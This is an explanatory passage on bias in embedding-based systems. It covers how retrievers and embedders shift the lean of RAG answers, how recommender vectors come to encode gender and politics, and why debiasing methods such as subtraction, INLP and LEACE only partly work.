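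The researchers first measured how strongly each model predicted "India" by attaching the word-prediction component of the original language model to the retriever and comparing the probabilities of the two countries. For each retriever, they then ran 1,000 such comparisons in which the model predicted the correct answer. DPR scored the passage with the predicted answer higher 62.5% of the time, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so 94.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the answer made no difference. The advantage tended to be larger when the prediction was stronger.

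Preferring true statements to false ones may seem harmless, so the researchers tested whether retrievers would choose a true passage on the wrong subject over a false one that addressed the question. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, they paired "Mukul Roy died in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Across similar pairs, the retrievers chose the passage on the wrong subject between 37% and 65% of the time, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B doing so most often.

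The most useful test for ordinary search used real passages and questions with several correct answers. All eight retrievers tended to rank evidence for an answer the model predicted above evidence for equally correct answers it did not predict. The predicted answers are probably more famous, and passages about them may be clearer, which could explain part of the difference.

In an example from Avigad and colleagues, a retriever might favour the most popular of several treatments for a medical condition. A model could similarly keep favouring an answer that has gone out of date since the model was trained. Such preferences can put less familiar people and ideas at a disadvantage even without an association with any social group.

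### The objection that search should match the query

A critic could reply that search engines are supposed to match a query's wording and would be less useful if they ignored what the asker wanted. A question about the costs of a higher minimum wage may retrieve more right-leaning articles simply because right-leaning outlets publish more about those costs.

The objection is weak in most of the cases above. The job descriptions in Wilson and Caliskan's study did not require applicants to be White or male, and the police queries did not mention race. A patient who writes in AAL needs the same answer as one who asks the same question in WME. Tang and colleagues accept that a patient's background can sometimes call for different documents, since conditions such as sickle cell disease are more common in some groups. But they argue that phrasing a question in AAL should not lower the quality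 of the answers.

The objection is much stronger for political questions, where the researchers concede that a similarity-based system should respond somewhat to the asker's politics. They reply that this expectation does not predict which retrievers respond or by how much, and that it assumes people need documents from their own side. A voter may phrase a question in partisan terms and still want to know whether its premise is true.

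Their data can't separate good matching from confirmation of the asker's views. The relevance judges marked each article only as relevant or not, so their labels don't show whether an article from the asker's side was more useful than the one it displaced. A finer test would have people grade how well each article answers the question without knowing its outlet. The test would then compare the ranks of equally useful articles from the two sides. Switching to keyword search would not avoid the problem, given how far BM25 leaned in the paired test.

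## How a retriever's lean reaches generated answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a lean in the ranking affects users only if it changes what the language model writes. The model may repeat a one-sided document or answer much as it would have without it. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) made 120 retrained versions of one embedder to measure how much of an embedder's lean ends up in the answers.

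### One scale for documents and answers

The researchers scored documents and answers the same way. A text scores 1 if it relates only to the first group, −1 if it relates only to the second, and 0 if it relates to both or neither. The lean is the average score over all questions, so it runs from −1 to 1. Positive values mean a lean towards women rather than men in the gender test, and a conservative rather than liberal lean in the political test.

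They measured this lean in three places:

- **E**, the embedder's lean, comes from the highest-ranked document for each question.
- **L**, the language model's own lean, comes from its answers when it receives no document.
- **R**, the lean of the whole system, comes from its answers when it receives that top document.

They then proposed a simple relation between the three:

R = s·E + L + noise

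The sensitivity, s, is the share of a change in the embedder's lean that passes through to the answers. The noise covers other influences on the answers, such as a document that has little to do with the question.

Suppose a retriever returns a document about a man for 70 of 100 questions and a document about a woman for the other 30. E is then (30 − 70)/100 = −0.4. If L is −0.3, s is 0.6 and there is no noise, R is 0.6 × (−0.4) − 0.3 = −0.54, so the system names 77 men and 23 women. Balanced answers would require E to rise to 0.5, or 75 documents about women and 25 about men. If the sensitivity s were only 0.2, they would require an E of 1.5, but E cannot exceed 1. A retriever that returned only documents about women would still leave R at −0.1.

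### Retraining the embedder

Kim and colleagues chose questions with acceptable answers on both sides, so that the lean could change without making any answer wrong. The gender test had 145 questions that asked for a public figure, such as an athlete known for breaking records. The political test had 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative statement to choose between.

The embedder was GTE-base, a model with 109 million parameters. The researchers retrained it contrastively, using documents about women or with conservative views as matches and documents about men or with liberal views as mismatches. To protect its general performance, they changed only the last few layers in some versions and blended the new weights with the original ones in others. They made 60 versions for each test, and each version took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor. They then picked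 20 versions per test, spread across the range of leans, and connected each one to six language models.

One of the gender questions asked who is known for leading a movement for civil rights and social justice. The original embedder retrieved a passage about Martin Luther King Jr., and Llama 405B named him. When a retrained version of the embedder retrieved a passage about Rosa Parks, the same language model named her. Both answers would pass a check for factual accuracy.

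Results were less uniform for a political question about the government's role in renewable energy. When the retrieved passage favoured free markets over government action, Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer, but Gemma 9B still chose government investment.

### A straight line with different slopes

For all six language models, the answers' lean rose roughly linearly with the embedder's. The table lists each model's own lean, its lean with the original embedder, and the embedder lean at which its answers would balance.

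| Language model | Gender: alone | Gender: with original embedder | Gender: embedder lean for balance | Politics: alone | Politics: with original embedder | Politics: embedder lean for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
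| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |

The original embedder leaned −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics, which allows a rough estimate of each model's sensitivity. With Llama 8B, for example, raising the embedder's gender lean from −0.25 to 0.38 moved the answers' lean from −0.62 to 0, a sensitivity of about 1. Across the six models, estimated sensitivity ranges from about 0.8 to 1.1 on gender and from about 0.1 (Gemma 27B) to 1.0 (Llama 405B) on politics.

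Kim and colleagues suggest that developers train language models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations but not to balance the public figures they name. The format of the test probably matters too. A model that has to give one name can repeat the name from the passage it has just received. In the political test, the model is given both answers and can choose the one the document argues against.

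The 109-million-parameter embedder could offset the lean of a language model thousands of times its size. In 11 of the 12 combinations, balanced answers required an embedder that leaned the opposite way from the original, so using such an embedder may be a way to reduce bias. This failed for Qwen 2 7B, which the researchers tested separately, because the model's political lean was too strong and its sensitivity too low.

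The political results contradict another implication of the equation, that a neutral embedder leaves the language model's own lean in place. Llama 405B leaned −0.81 without documents, yet its answers balanced at an embedder lean of 0.04. Its answers would have been almost balanced with a neutral embedder, so the equation's "noise" would have to be nearly 0.8, about as large as the model's own lean. The document seems to replace much of what the model would otherwise have said. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". The slope is therefore more informative than the rest of the equation, and a developer would have to measure the answers' lean with a neutral embedder separately for each system.

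### The mix of documents matters, whatever produced it

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues found the same straight-line relation for politics without retraining an embedder. They kept liberal and conservative documents in separate collections, found the best match in each, and gave the language model one of the two, chosen with a preset probability. The relation held for all four models they tested. An embedder, a skewed collection and a reranker should therefore have similar effects on the answers if they supply the same mix of equally relevant documents.

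The experiment also showed that a document can lead a model to take a side when it otherwise would not. Adding one cut the share of cases in which Mistral declined to choose from 73.5% to 0.5%, and Gemma's share from 85.5% to 8%.

E depends on the collection as well as the embedder. Kim and colleagues measured a gender lean of −0.25 for GTE-base on passages from Wikipedia, and −0.52 on a small validation collection with two documents about men and two about women for every question. The second figure is better evidence of a lean in the embedder itself, because the collection was balanced. It could still partly reflect fame, if the men in those documents were better known as answers to the questions.

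The researchers also held the embedder fixed and varied the balance of the collection. The lean of the answers again changed linearly with that balance, except when the embedder had been very heavily retrained. A version of the embedder that produced balanced answers from a balanced collection still did so when the collection shifted slightly.

### The retrieval score barely changed

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained embedders on seven tasks from BEIR, a public collection of retrieval tests, using nDCG@1, which scores only the first result. The original embedder scored 0.526, and the versions that balanced the answers on gender scored between 0.519 and 0.528. Their lean, however, had moved from −0.25 to between 0.32 and 0.38. If each retrieved document were about either women or men, this shift would raise the share about women from about 38% to about two-thirds. A developer who compared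 the models by nDCG@1 would have no reason to suspect the shift.

The political versions scored between 0.481 and 0.526. The lowest score is about 9% below the original's, a drop that a developer with both models might notice. Without the original for comparison, the retrained model would look slightly weaker. On a small question-answering test, accuracy held up at first as the lean reversed but fell with heavier retraining, which limited how far the researchers could push the lean.

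When the researchers strengthened the part of each query vector that pointed towards "female", without changing the embedder, the score fell to between 0.38 and 0.42. Retraining the embedder lowered the score much less, perhaps because the training documents were relevant to the questions as well as being on the chosen side.

The researchers were trying to reduce bias and did not try to hide what they had changed. Someone who wanted to misuse an embedder could retrain it in the same way, but a tester looking for this lean could easily find it by running the 145 gender questions through both versions and counting the men and women in the top documents. The experiment is therefore evidence that the usual checks miss a lean, but it provides little evidence about whether a test designed to find one would also miss it.

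### When the model reads several documents

Most RAG systems give the language model more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the relation to two, three and five documents by giving each position its own sensitivity:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

Here E₁ is the average lean of the documents in first place, w₁ is the model's sensitivity to that position, and b is the lean that remains when the documents are neutral at every position. Suppose w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is 0.2 and b is −0.1. If a liberal document always comes first and a conservative one second, R is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. If they are swapped, R is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The model receives the same two documents in both cases, so an embedder can affect the answers just by changing the order of the documents.

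The gender test shows how much retrieval can add to a model's lean. The collection consisted of biographies of historical figures, about three-quarters of them men, and each question had both a man and a woman as suitable answers, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher. Llama 8B was almost balanced without documents, at −0.07, but its lean was −0.80 with one document and −0.66 with five. In the politics test, where the collection was balanced, five documents instead reduced Llama's liberal lean from −0.72 to −0.25.

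To estimate the sensitivities, the researchers tried many mixes of documents, including 243 for the five-document systems. They fitted the equation to four-fifths of the mixes and used it to predict the lean for the rest. They scored the predictions with R² (unrelated to the R in the equation), which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For politics, R² was between 0.90 and 0.99. For gender, it was about 0.99 with two documents.

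Llama's answers depended mostly on the first documents in both tests. Qwen's depended fairly evenly on all the documents in the politics test, but more on the later ones in the gender test. The document at any one position had less influence when there were more documents.

Some of the gender predictions became much less reliable with more documents. With five documents, R² fell to 0.40 for Gemma. Gemma also declined to answer more than half of the gender questions in ordinary use in that setting, and each refusal counts as zero, which may explain part of the drop. The equation also underestimated some of the most extreme leans, especially for Qwen. A few positions had negative sensitivities, meaning that a document about a woman in that position went with slightly more answers naming men. The equation assumes that each document adds an effect independent of the others, but these results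 suggest that the documents interact.

The researchers also used the equation to select documents that should bring the lean of the answers within 0.1 of zero. The measured lean fell within that range in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents. Gemma's answers fell outside it in all three political tests, as did those of three of the four models on gender with five documents. The equation is a useful guide to the direction and rough size of an effect, but a developer would still need to check the answers.

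### Two groups, automatic labels and newer models

All these experiments divide people or opinions into two groups, so a lean of zero can mean that every answer is even-handed, that half are strongly liberal and half strongly conservative, or that the model refuses every question. The experiments also leave out non-binary people and political positions outside the two camps.

Kim and colleagues also relied on GPT-4o-mini to label the documents. On 100 political texts, its choice of left, centre or right matched people's labels 60% of the time, nearly as often as people matched one another, which was only 64%. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the documents used for retraining, so the embedders may have partly learned how it labels texts. The political answers avoid this problem because the dataset already had a label for each option, and they still shifted with the embedder.

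The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and in the political tests they only chose between two statements. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, which wrote answers of three to five sentences to 210 controversial questions. Each model received five documents retrieved from a collection tilted towards one side or the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, switching collections moved the answers by 0.41 for Gemma 4 and 0.81 for Llama 4, with the other three models in between. The prompt told the models to use only the retrieved documents, which probably increased the effect. The researchers changed the collection, not the embedder, so the figures aren't sensitivities in Kim's sense, but they show that the mix of retrieved documents still affects newer models' answers.

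A balanced mix of articles can still produce a slanted answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave language models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same news story. They then checked which facts each answer repeated, especially facts that could sway a reader if selectively emphasised. People agreed only moderately on which facts these were. The models repeated such facts more often from some sides than others, and newer or larger models were no less biased. The side they favoured most changed between generations of models, so a developer who replaces the language model has to measure the answers' lean again, even if the embedder and documents stay the same.

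## How the geometry steers recommendations

The vectors behind search and generated answers come mostly from text, but many recommenders learn theirs from behaviour, such as clicks, follows, shares and listening. These recommenders can group users by gender or politics even if their data includes neither label.

### How behaviour becomes a vector

Recommenders commonly use matrix factorisation, which word2vec in effect applies to word counts. They start with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell r records how often the user chose the item. The method gives every user a short vector p and every item a short vector q, and predicts r as their dot product, p · q. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce the total squared error, the sum of (r − p · q)² over the table.

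In this invented example, three users share links to three publications. The vectors are in brackets, and each cell shows the number of shares, which equals the dot product of the user's and publication's vectors.

| User | Left-wing magazine (2, 0) | Right-wing magazine (0, 2) | National newspaper (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

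A new user, Dev, shares the left-wing magazine twice, the newspaper once and the right-wing magazine never. Dev's vector starts at (0.5, 0.5), which predicts one share of the left-wing magazine. A training step corrects part of the error by moving the user's vector along the item's:

new p = p + 0.1 × (r − p · q) × q

The error is 2 − 1 = 1, so the step adds 0.1 × (2, 0) and the vector becomes (0.7, 0.5). For the right-wing magazine, the prediction is 1 and the true count is 0, so the next step changes the vector to (0.7, 0.3). After many steps, the vector settles at (1, 0), which fits all three counts.

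Suppose there is also a left-wing podcast site with the vector (3, 0) and a right-wing one with (0, 3). Dev has visited neither, but the predicted scores are 3 and 0, so the system recommends the left-wing site. The table includes political labels only for the reader; the program has just the counts, which are enough to produce a political component. A gender component can arise in the same way if men and women tend to choose different items.

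### Gender in podcast vectors

*Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues at Spotify, 2023) looked for a gender component in a production-level podcast recommender. The researchers trained the model once with users' gender as an input and once without, then examined the vectors of 19,000 US users, half of them women, and 31,181 English-language podcasts.

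When the model received gender as an input, a linear classifier could tell women from men by their vectors 99.3% of the time. Without that input, accuracy fell to about 82–83%, which is far above chance. Women's and men's listening habits differ enough for the model to recover much of the withheld information.

The researchers also adapted WEAT, with users as the attribute sets and podcasts as the targets. True crime podcasts lay closer to female users and sports podcasts closer to male users. Dropping gender reduced the total difference in association by about 22%, but the effect size, which measures consistency, not magnitude, fell only from 1.81 to 1.78.

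The podcasts' own vectors kept almost all their information about listeners' gender when the recommender was trained without gender. A classifier given the average vector of each user's top three podcasts predicted the user's gender with 83.2% accuracy if the recommender had been trained with gender, and 82.9% if it had not. A team that reuses these vectors in another product could therefore import gender information even if it leaves gender out of its own data.

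Beattie and colleagues chose the two genres because their audiences were known to be skewed, so some of the association is accurate. The association becomes a problem if the system steers a woman towards true crime that she would not have chosen herself, because other women like it. The study can't show how often this happens, because it tested offline only the stage that proposes candidates and did not compare the final recommendations.

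### Politics in social media vectors

Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained a recommender on links shared by about 40,000 French Twitter users. They built on an earlier study by Faverjon and Ramaciotti, *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, which had found political dimensions in such a model. They measured these dimensions and tested the effect of weakening them.

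The model used matrix factorisation with 12 numbers per vector and received no information about politics. On average, 35% of its top ten recommendations were sites the user had shared in data held back from training. The researchers estimated each user's politics separately, from the politicians the user followed.

For each of the 12 numbers, the researchers measured how many standard deviations users at each point on the left–right scale lay from the overall average, then averaged those distances across the scale. One number tracked how far left users were and scored 0.94, and another tracked how far right they were and scored 0.59. No number scored above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. News sites followed the same pattern, with left-wing outlets 1.77 standard deviations from the average on the "left" number.

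The researchers then shrank those two numbers in both the user and the item vectors. Halving them cuts their contribution to the dot product to a quarter, and setting them to zero removes it. As the numbers shrank, recommendations for every political group moved towards the centre. Accuracy fell by between 0.02 for right-leaning users and 0.11 for the far left. The two numbers therefore affected this model's recommendations, although the model was much simpler than those platforms use and its users were unusually interested in politics.

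In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied more than 2.5 million "Who to follow" recommendations from X, formerly Twitter, that 682 volunteers in France supplied through a browser extension. The researchers did not have X's vectors, so they used its published design to estimate 256-number vectors that best explained these recommendations and the follower network.

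To test the reconstruction, they mixed accounts that X had recommended with 100 random accounts that it had not, all of them followed by someone the user followed. The model's first choice was a real recommendation 72.5% of the time. They then searched for the direction that best matched each attribute:

| Attribute | Correlation with the best direction |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.887 |
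| Hostility to elites | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
| Gender | 0.384 |

Left–right estimates were available for 8,249 accounts. With that many accounts and 256 numbers per account, a search through pure noise would typically find a correlation of about 0.18, so chance can't explain the observed correlation of 0.887. But the political estimates and the reconstructed vectors both drew on who follows whom, which probably raised the correlation. X's own vectors may encode politics more or less strongly than the reconstructed ones do.

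When the researchers removed the political directions, the accounts recommended to each user became more politically varied but still posted about nearly the same topics. But in Faverjon and colleagues' experiment, variety fell because mainstream news sites replaced partisan ones. So the effect of removing a political component depends on what is left to recommend.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also point out that EU data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveals political opinions unless people explicitly consent, and that a recommender may produce such data without anyone intending it to.

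### Vectors, ranking and users' choices

A feed's skew may come from steps other than comparing vectors, and X's documentation describes several. X published its feed code in January 2026 and said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. According to *x algorithm*, the guide to the code, the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a two-tower model retrieves from the rest of the platform by dot product. Another model then ranks the posts by how likely the user is to like them, reply or otherwise engage, and filters remove some.

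Someone with access to every stage could measure which stages introduce a political lean. Suppose 50% of the political posts on a platform lean left. For one user, the left-leaning share is 65% among retrieved posts, 60% among those shown and 80% among those the user clicks. Retrieval added 15 points, ranking and filtering removed 5, and the user's choice of what to click added 20. This calculation understates the user's role, because earlier clicks helped form the vector used for retrieval.

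Outside researchers usually see only the finished feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds for the same users in 2023. The chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so it mainly reflects the user's choices. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common, liberal posts were 1.0 point more common, and posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common. These differences come from the algorithm as a whole, so the comparison can't separate the effects of retrieval from those of ranking.

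Since 2019, YouTube viewing seems to have mostly reflected users' own preferences rather than the algorithm, and recommendations have, if anything, had a moderating effect, according to *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024). The researchers gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, then compared what the accounts watched when they kept copying those people with what they watched when they followed recommendations.

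Recommendations can shift after a user watches a single video. In *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, automated accounts watched videos from one political category at a time. After one left-wing video, 78% of the recommendations that the researchers could classify were also left-wing. After one far-right video, 50% were also far-right. Because the accounts followed a script, these results show how the system reacts to a choice but are weak evidence of what real viewers would watch next.

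### When recommendations become training data

A recommender influences the behaviour it later learns from. In the earlier example, Dev's vector is (1, 0), so the system recommends the left-wing podcast site and never shows the right-wing one. Dev can then share only the left-wing site. If the next round of training treats every missing share as a zero, a site Dev never saw counts the same as one Dev had no interest in. Dev's vector then stays at (1, 0), even if Dev would have liked some of the right-wing podcasts.

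Gauthier and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence for part of this loop. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched group's political attitudes also became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but their party identification did not change.

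The new follows changed what people would see even with the algorithm off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithmic feed than in those of the other group. This estimate comes from the smaller number of participants who installed a browser extension. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their follows or attitudes, perhaps because they kept following the accounts they had already found.

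X learns its vectors partly from follows, so exposure changed a kind of data that X uses for training. But the researchers didn't observe X retraining its model, so they couldn't measure whether the next set of vectors leaned further.

Simulations can model the whole feedback loop, but their results depend on assumptions about how people respond. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet added connections suggested by well-known recommendation methods to real Twitter networks, then let each simulated user's opinions drift towards those of the user's contacts. Some methods increased polarisation and others reduced it, so feedback doesn't always amplify a lean.

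### Recommenders that read the items

Learning from behaviour works poorly for a new item, because nobody has clicked on it yet. A text embedder can place the item at once from its description, but it may also carry over associations from language. If a podcast's description resembles text about women, the embedder may place the podcast closer to female users before anyone has listened to it. Later clicks may correct the placement, but only if the system shows the podcast to a wide enough audience.

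Large platforms have begun to use language models for this stage. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn adapted a generative language model to retrieve posts in real time. Such a system can combine associations from the model's original training with associations from users' behaviour, and an audit of the clicks alone would miss those from the original training.

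A language model can also choose posts directly, without comparing vectors for users and items. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model repeatedly received 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and picked ten. The researchers used six prompts with different criteria, such as choosing informative posts or posts likely to attract engagement. In total, this produced 5,400 top-ten lists from 540,000 displayed posts. The models saw only the posts' text, not their authors or likes, and did not tailor the lists to any user.

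All three models tended to choose posts that were more polarised than the pool average. This preference was strong even when the prompt was only "Rank these posts", so leaving out an objective did not make the selection neutral. The toxicity of the chosen posts depended much more on the prompt. Claude and Gemini favoured toxic posts when asked for engagement and avoided them when asked for informative content.

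On X, the models also favoured left-leaning authors, whose share rose from 17.9% of the pool to about 27% of the selected posts. Right-leaning authors remained the larger group, though their share fell from 43.4% to about 39%. This preference was strongest when the prompt asked for posts that would provoke debate and almost disappeared when it asked for popular ones. Other language models had inferred the authors' politics from their profiles and posts, and left more than a third of them unclassified.

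To find out what drove the selections, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict which posts the models would select. The most useful features were polarisation, topic and toxicity. The author's politics, gender and minority status added almost nothing once the classifier had the other features. The political skew therefore seems to have arisen because left-leaning authors' posts more often had qualities the models selected for. Hiding authors' identities would not remove the skew, because the models were never given that information.

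These results may not carry over to X's current feed. Its ranking model is based on xAI's language model Grok, but it uses each user's history of likes, replies and shares. Bluesky's Attie is closer to the experiment because it uses Claude to build feeds from users' written requests. But those requests express personal preferences, which the audit left out and which could strengthen or weaken the models' default leanings.

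## Why removing bias from embeddings works only in part

The associations that bias search results, generated answers and recommendations are hard to remove from an embedding model. Developers can delete the most obvious sign of gender from a vector, but the rest often contains much of the same information.

### Subtracting a direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove the gender direction they had found in word vectors. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, and v is a word's vector, the new vector is

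v' = v − (v · g)g

Multiplying the word's projection, v · g, by g gives the part of the vector v that lies along the gender direction, and debiasing subtracts this part from v.

Suppose vectors have two entries and g is (0, 1), so the second entry records gender. "She" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (0.6, −0.8) and "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6). "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". The projection of "nurse" onto g is 0.6, so the method subtracts 0.6g to get (0.8, 0) and rescales the result to (1, 0). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.6 with both pronouns.

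Bolukbasi and colleagues apply this step, called neutralising, to every word that is not gendered by definition. A second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which can differ in more than gender. In the Google News vectors, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Suppose "grandmother" is (0.96, 0.28), "grandfather" is (0.80, −0.60) and "babysit", once neutralised, is (1, 0). The similarity of "babysit" is still 0.96 to "grandmother" and 0.80 to "grandfather". Equalising replaces the first entry of both grandparent vectors with their average, 0.88, and gives them opposite second entries that restore their length to 1. They become (0.88, 0.47) and (0.88, −0.47), so "babysit" is equally close to both. But equalising also erases legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new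 rule.

The method worked well on the researchers' own tests. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the change, and 6% afterwards. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the new ones with "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by no more than 0.4 points.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

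Neutralising two words changes their dot product, before rescaling, by the product of their projections:

v' · w' = v · w − (v · g)(w · g)

The average size of an occupation's projection on the gender direction was about 0.08, so removing that direction changes the similarity between two such occupations by only about 0.0064. Even for two words with projections of 0.3, the change is about 0.09. Most words therefore keep their old neighbours. "Nurse" becomes equally close to "he" and "she" but stays near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

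Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the old pattern survives. They examined the vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues and a second set, GN-GloVe, whose developers had trained it to concentrate gender in the last entry of each vector so that users could drop that entry. They ran three of their tests on both sets:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, according to the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups without any gender labels.
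- **Prediction.** They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and asked it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others.
- **Neighbours.** For each profession, they counted the stereotypically male words among its nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the profession's original lean.

| Test | Subtraction: before | Subtraction: after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
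|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% on the first two tests. Both used the words with the strongest original bias, so the percentages probably overstate how much bias remains in a typical word. But those words are also the most likely to cause problems. Gonen and Goldberg worry less about the distance between "nurse" and "she" than about a CV classifier that learns to favour some stereotyped words and extends the preference to nearby words in the embedding.

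The subtraction can also make the bias harder to notice. The usual check measures a word's projection on the gender direction, which the method sets to zero, so the vectors pass whether or not the words' neighbours have changed. Some other checks still detect the bias. When Gonen and Goldberg ran WEAT with male and female names, the association with career and family words remained highly significant. However, they used the original vectors to decide which words had been biased. Someone who receives only the debiased vectors would have to find a list of stereotyped words elsewhere.

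### Erasing a concept from every linear reader

Concept erasure has the stricter goal of altering the vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict the attribute. Subtracting one direction rarely achieves this, because several directions can each capture part of the attribute. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats both steps on the altered vectors.

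Each round also deletes any other information that lies along the removed direction. One experiment used INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors. After 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the groups' averages could hide gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the space less.

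*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can predict group membership no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual training losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is never lower than its loss on the group's average vector. If men and women have the same average vector, the classifier makes the same prediction for both averages, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

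The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original vector. If the attribute has two groups, this removes just one dimension.

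The guarantee matters for dense retrieval because, for a fixed query, the dot product is a linear function of the document's vector. If a developer applies LEACE to the vectors of a collection of CVs and does not rescale them afterwards, men's and women's CVs will have the same average score for every query. The top ten may still be unbalanced, because it depends on the highest scores, not the average.

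Nonlinear classifiers can also recover gender despite the guarantee. Suppose that after erasure one number remains, and it is −1 or 1 for men and −3 or 3 for women, with each value equally common within its group. Both averages are zero, so a standard linear classifier learns nothing. A classifier that squares the number gets 1 for every man and 9 for every woman.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in image embeddings. The researchers applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural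 network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

Researchers have also tried to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, uses a neural network to choose each projection. But according to *LEACE*, earlier nonlinear methods that protected against one kind of classifier did not generalise well to others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the vector, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

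### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Erasure can itself create a bias if the attribute is correlated with something the application needs. Imagine a collection of CVs in which 90% of the women are nurses and 10% are engineers, while the men are the other way round. For the query "nurse", every nurse scores 1 and every engineer scores 0. The average is 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men. The simplest way to make the averages equal is to subtract 0.8 from every woman's score:

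| CV | Original score | Score after equalising the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female engineer | 0 | −0.8 |
| Male engineer | 0 | 0 |

The scores no longer differ by gender on average, but every male nurse now ranks above every female nurse. Before the change, gender did not affect how nurses ranked.

Real erasers can spread the change differently, but He and colleagues proved that they cannot avoid the conflict. If a binary attribute is correlated with a binary task, and the vectors keep any linear information about the task, then attribute groups with the same average vector overall must have different averages within at least one task group.

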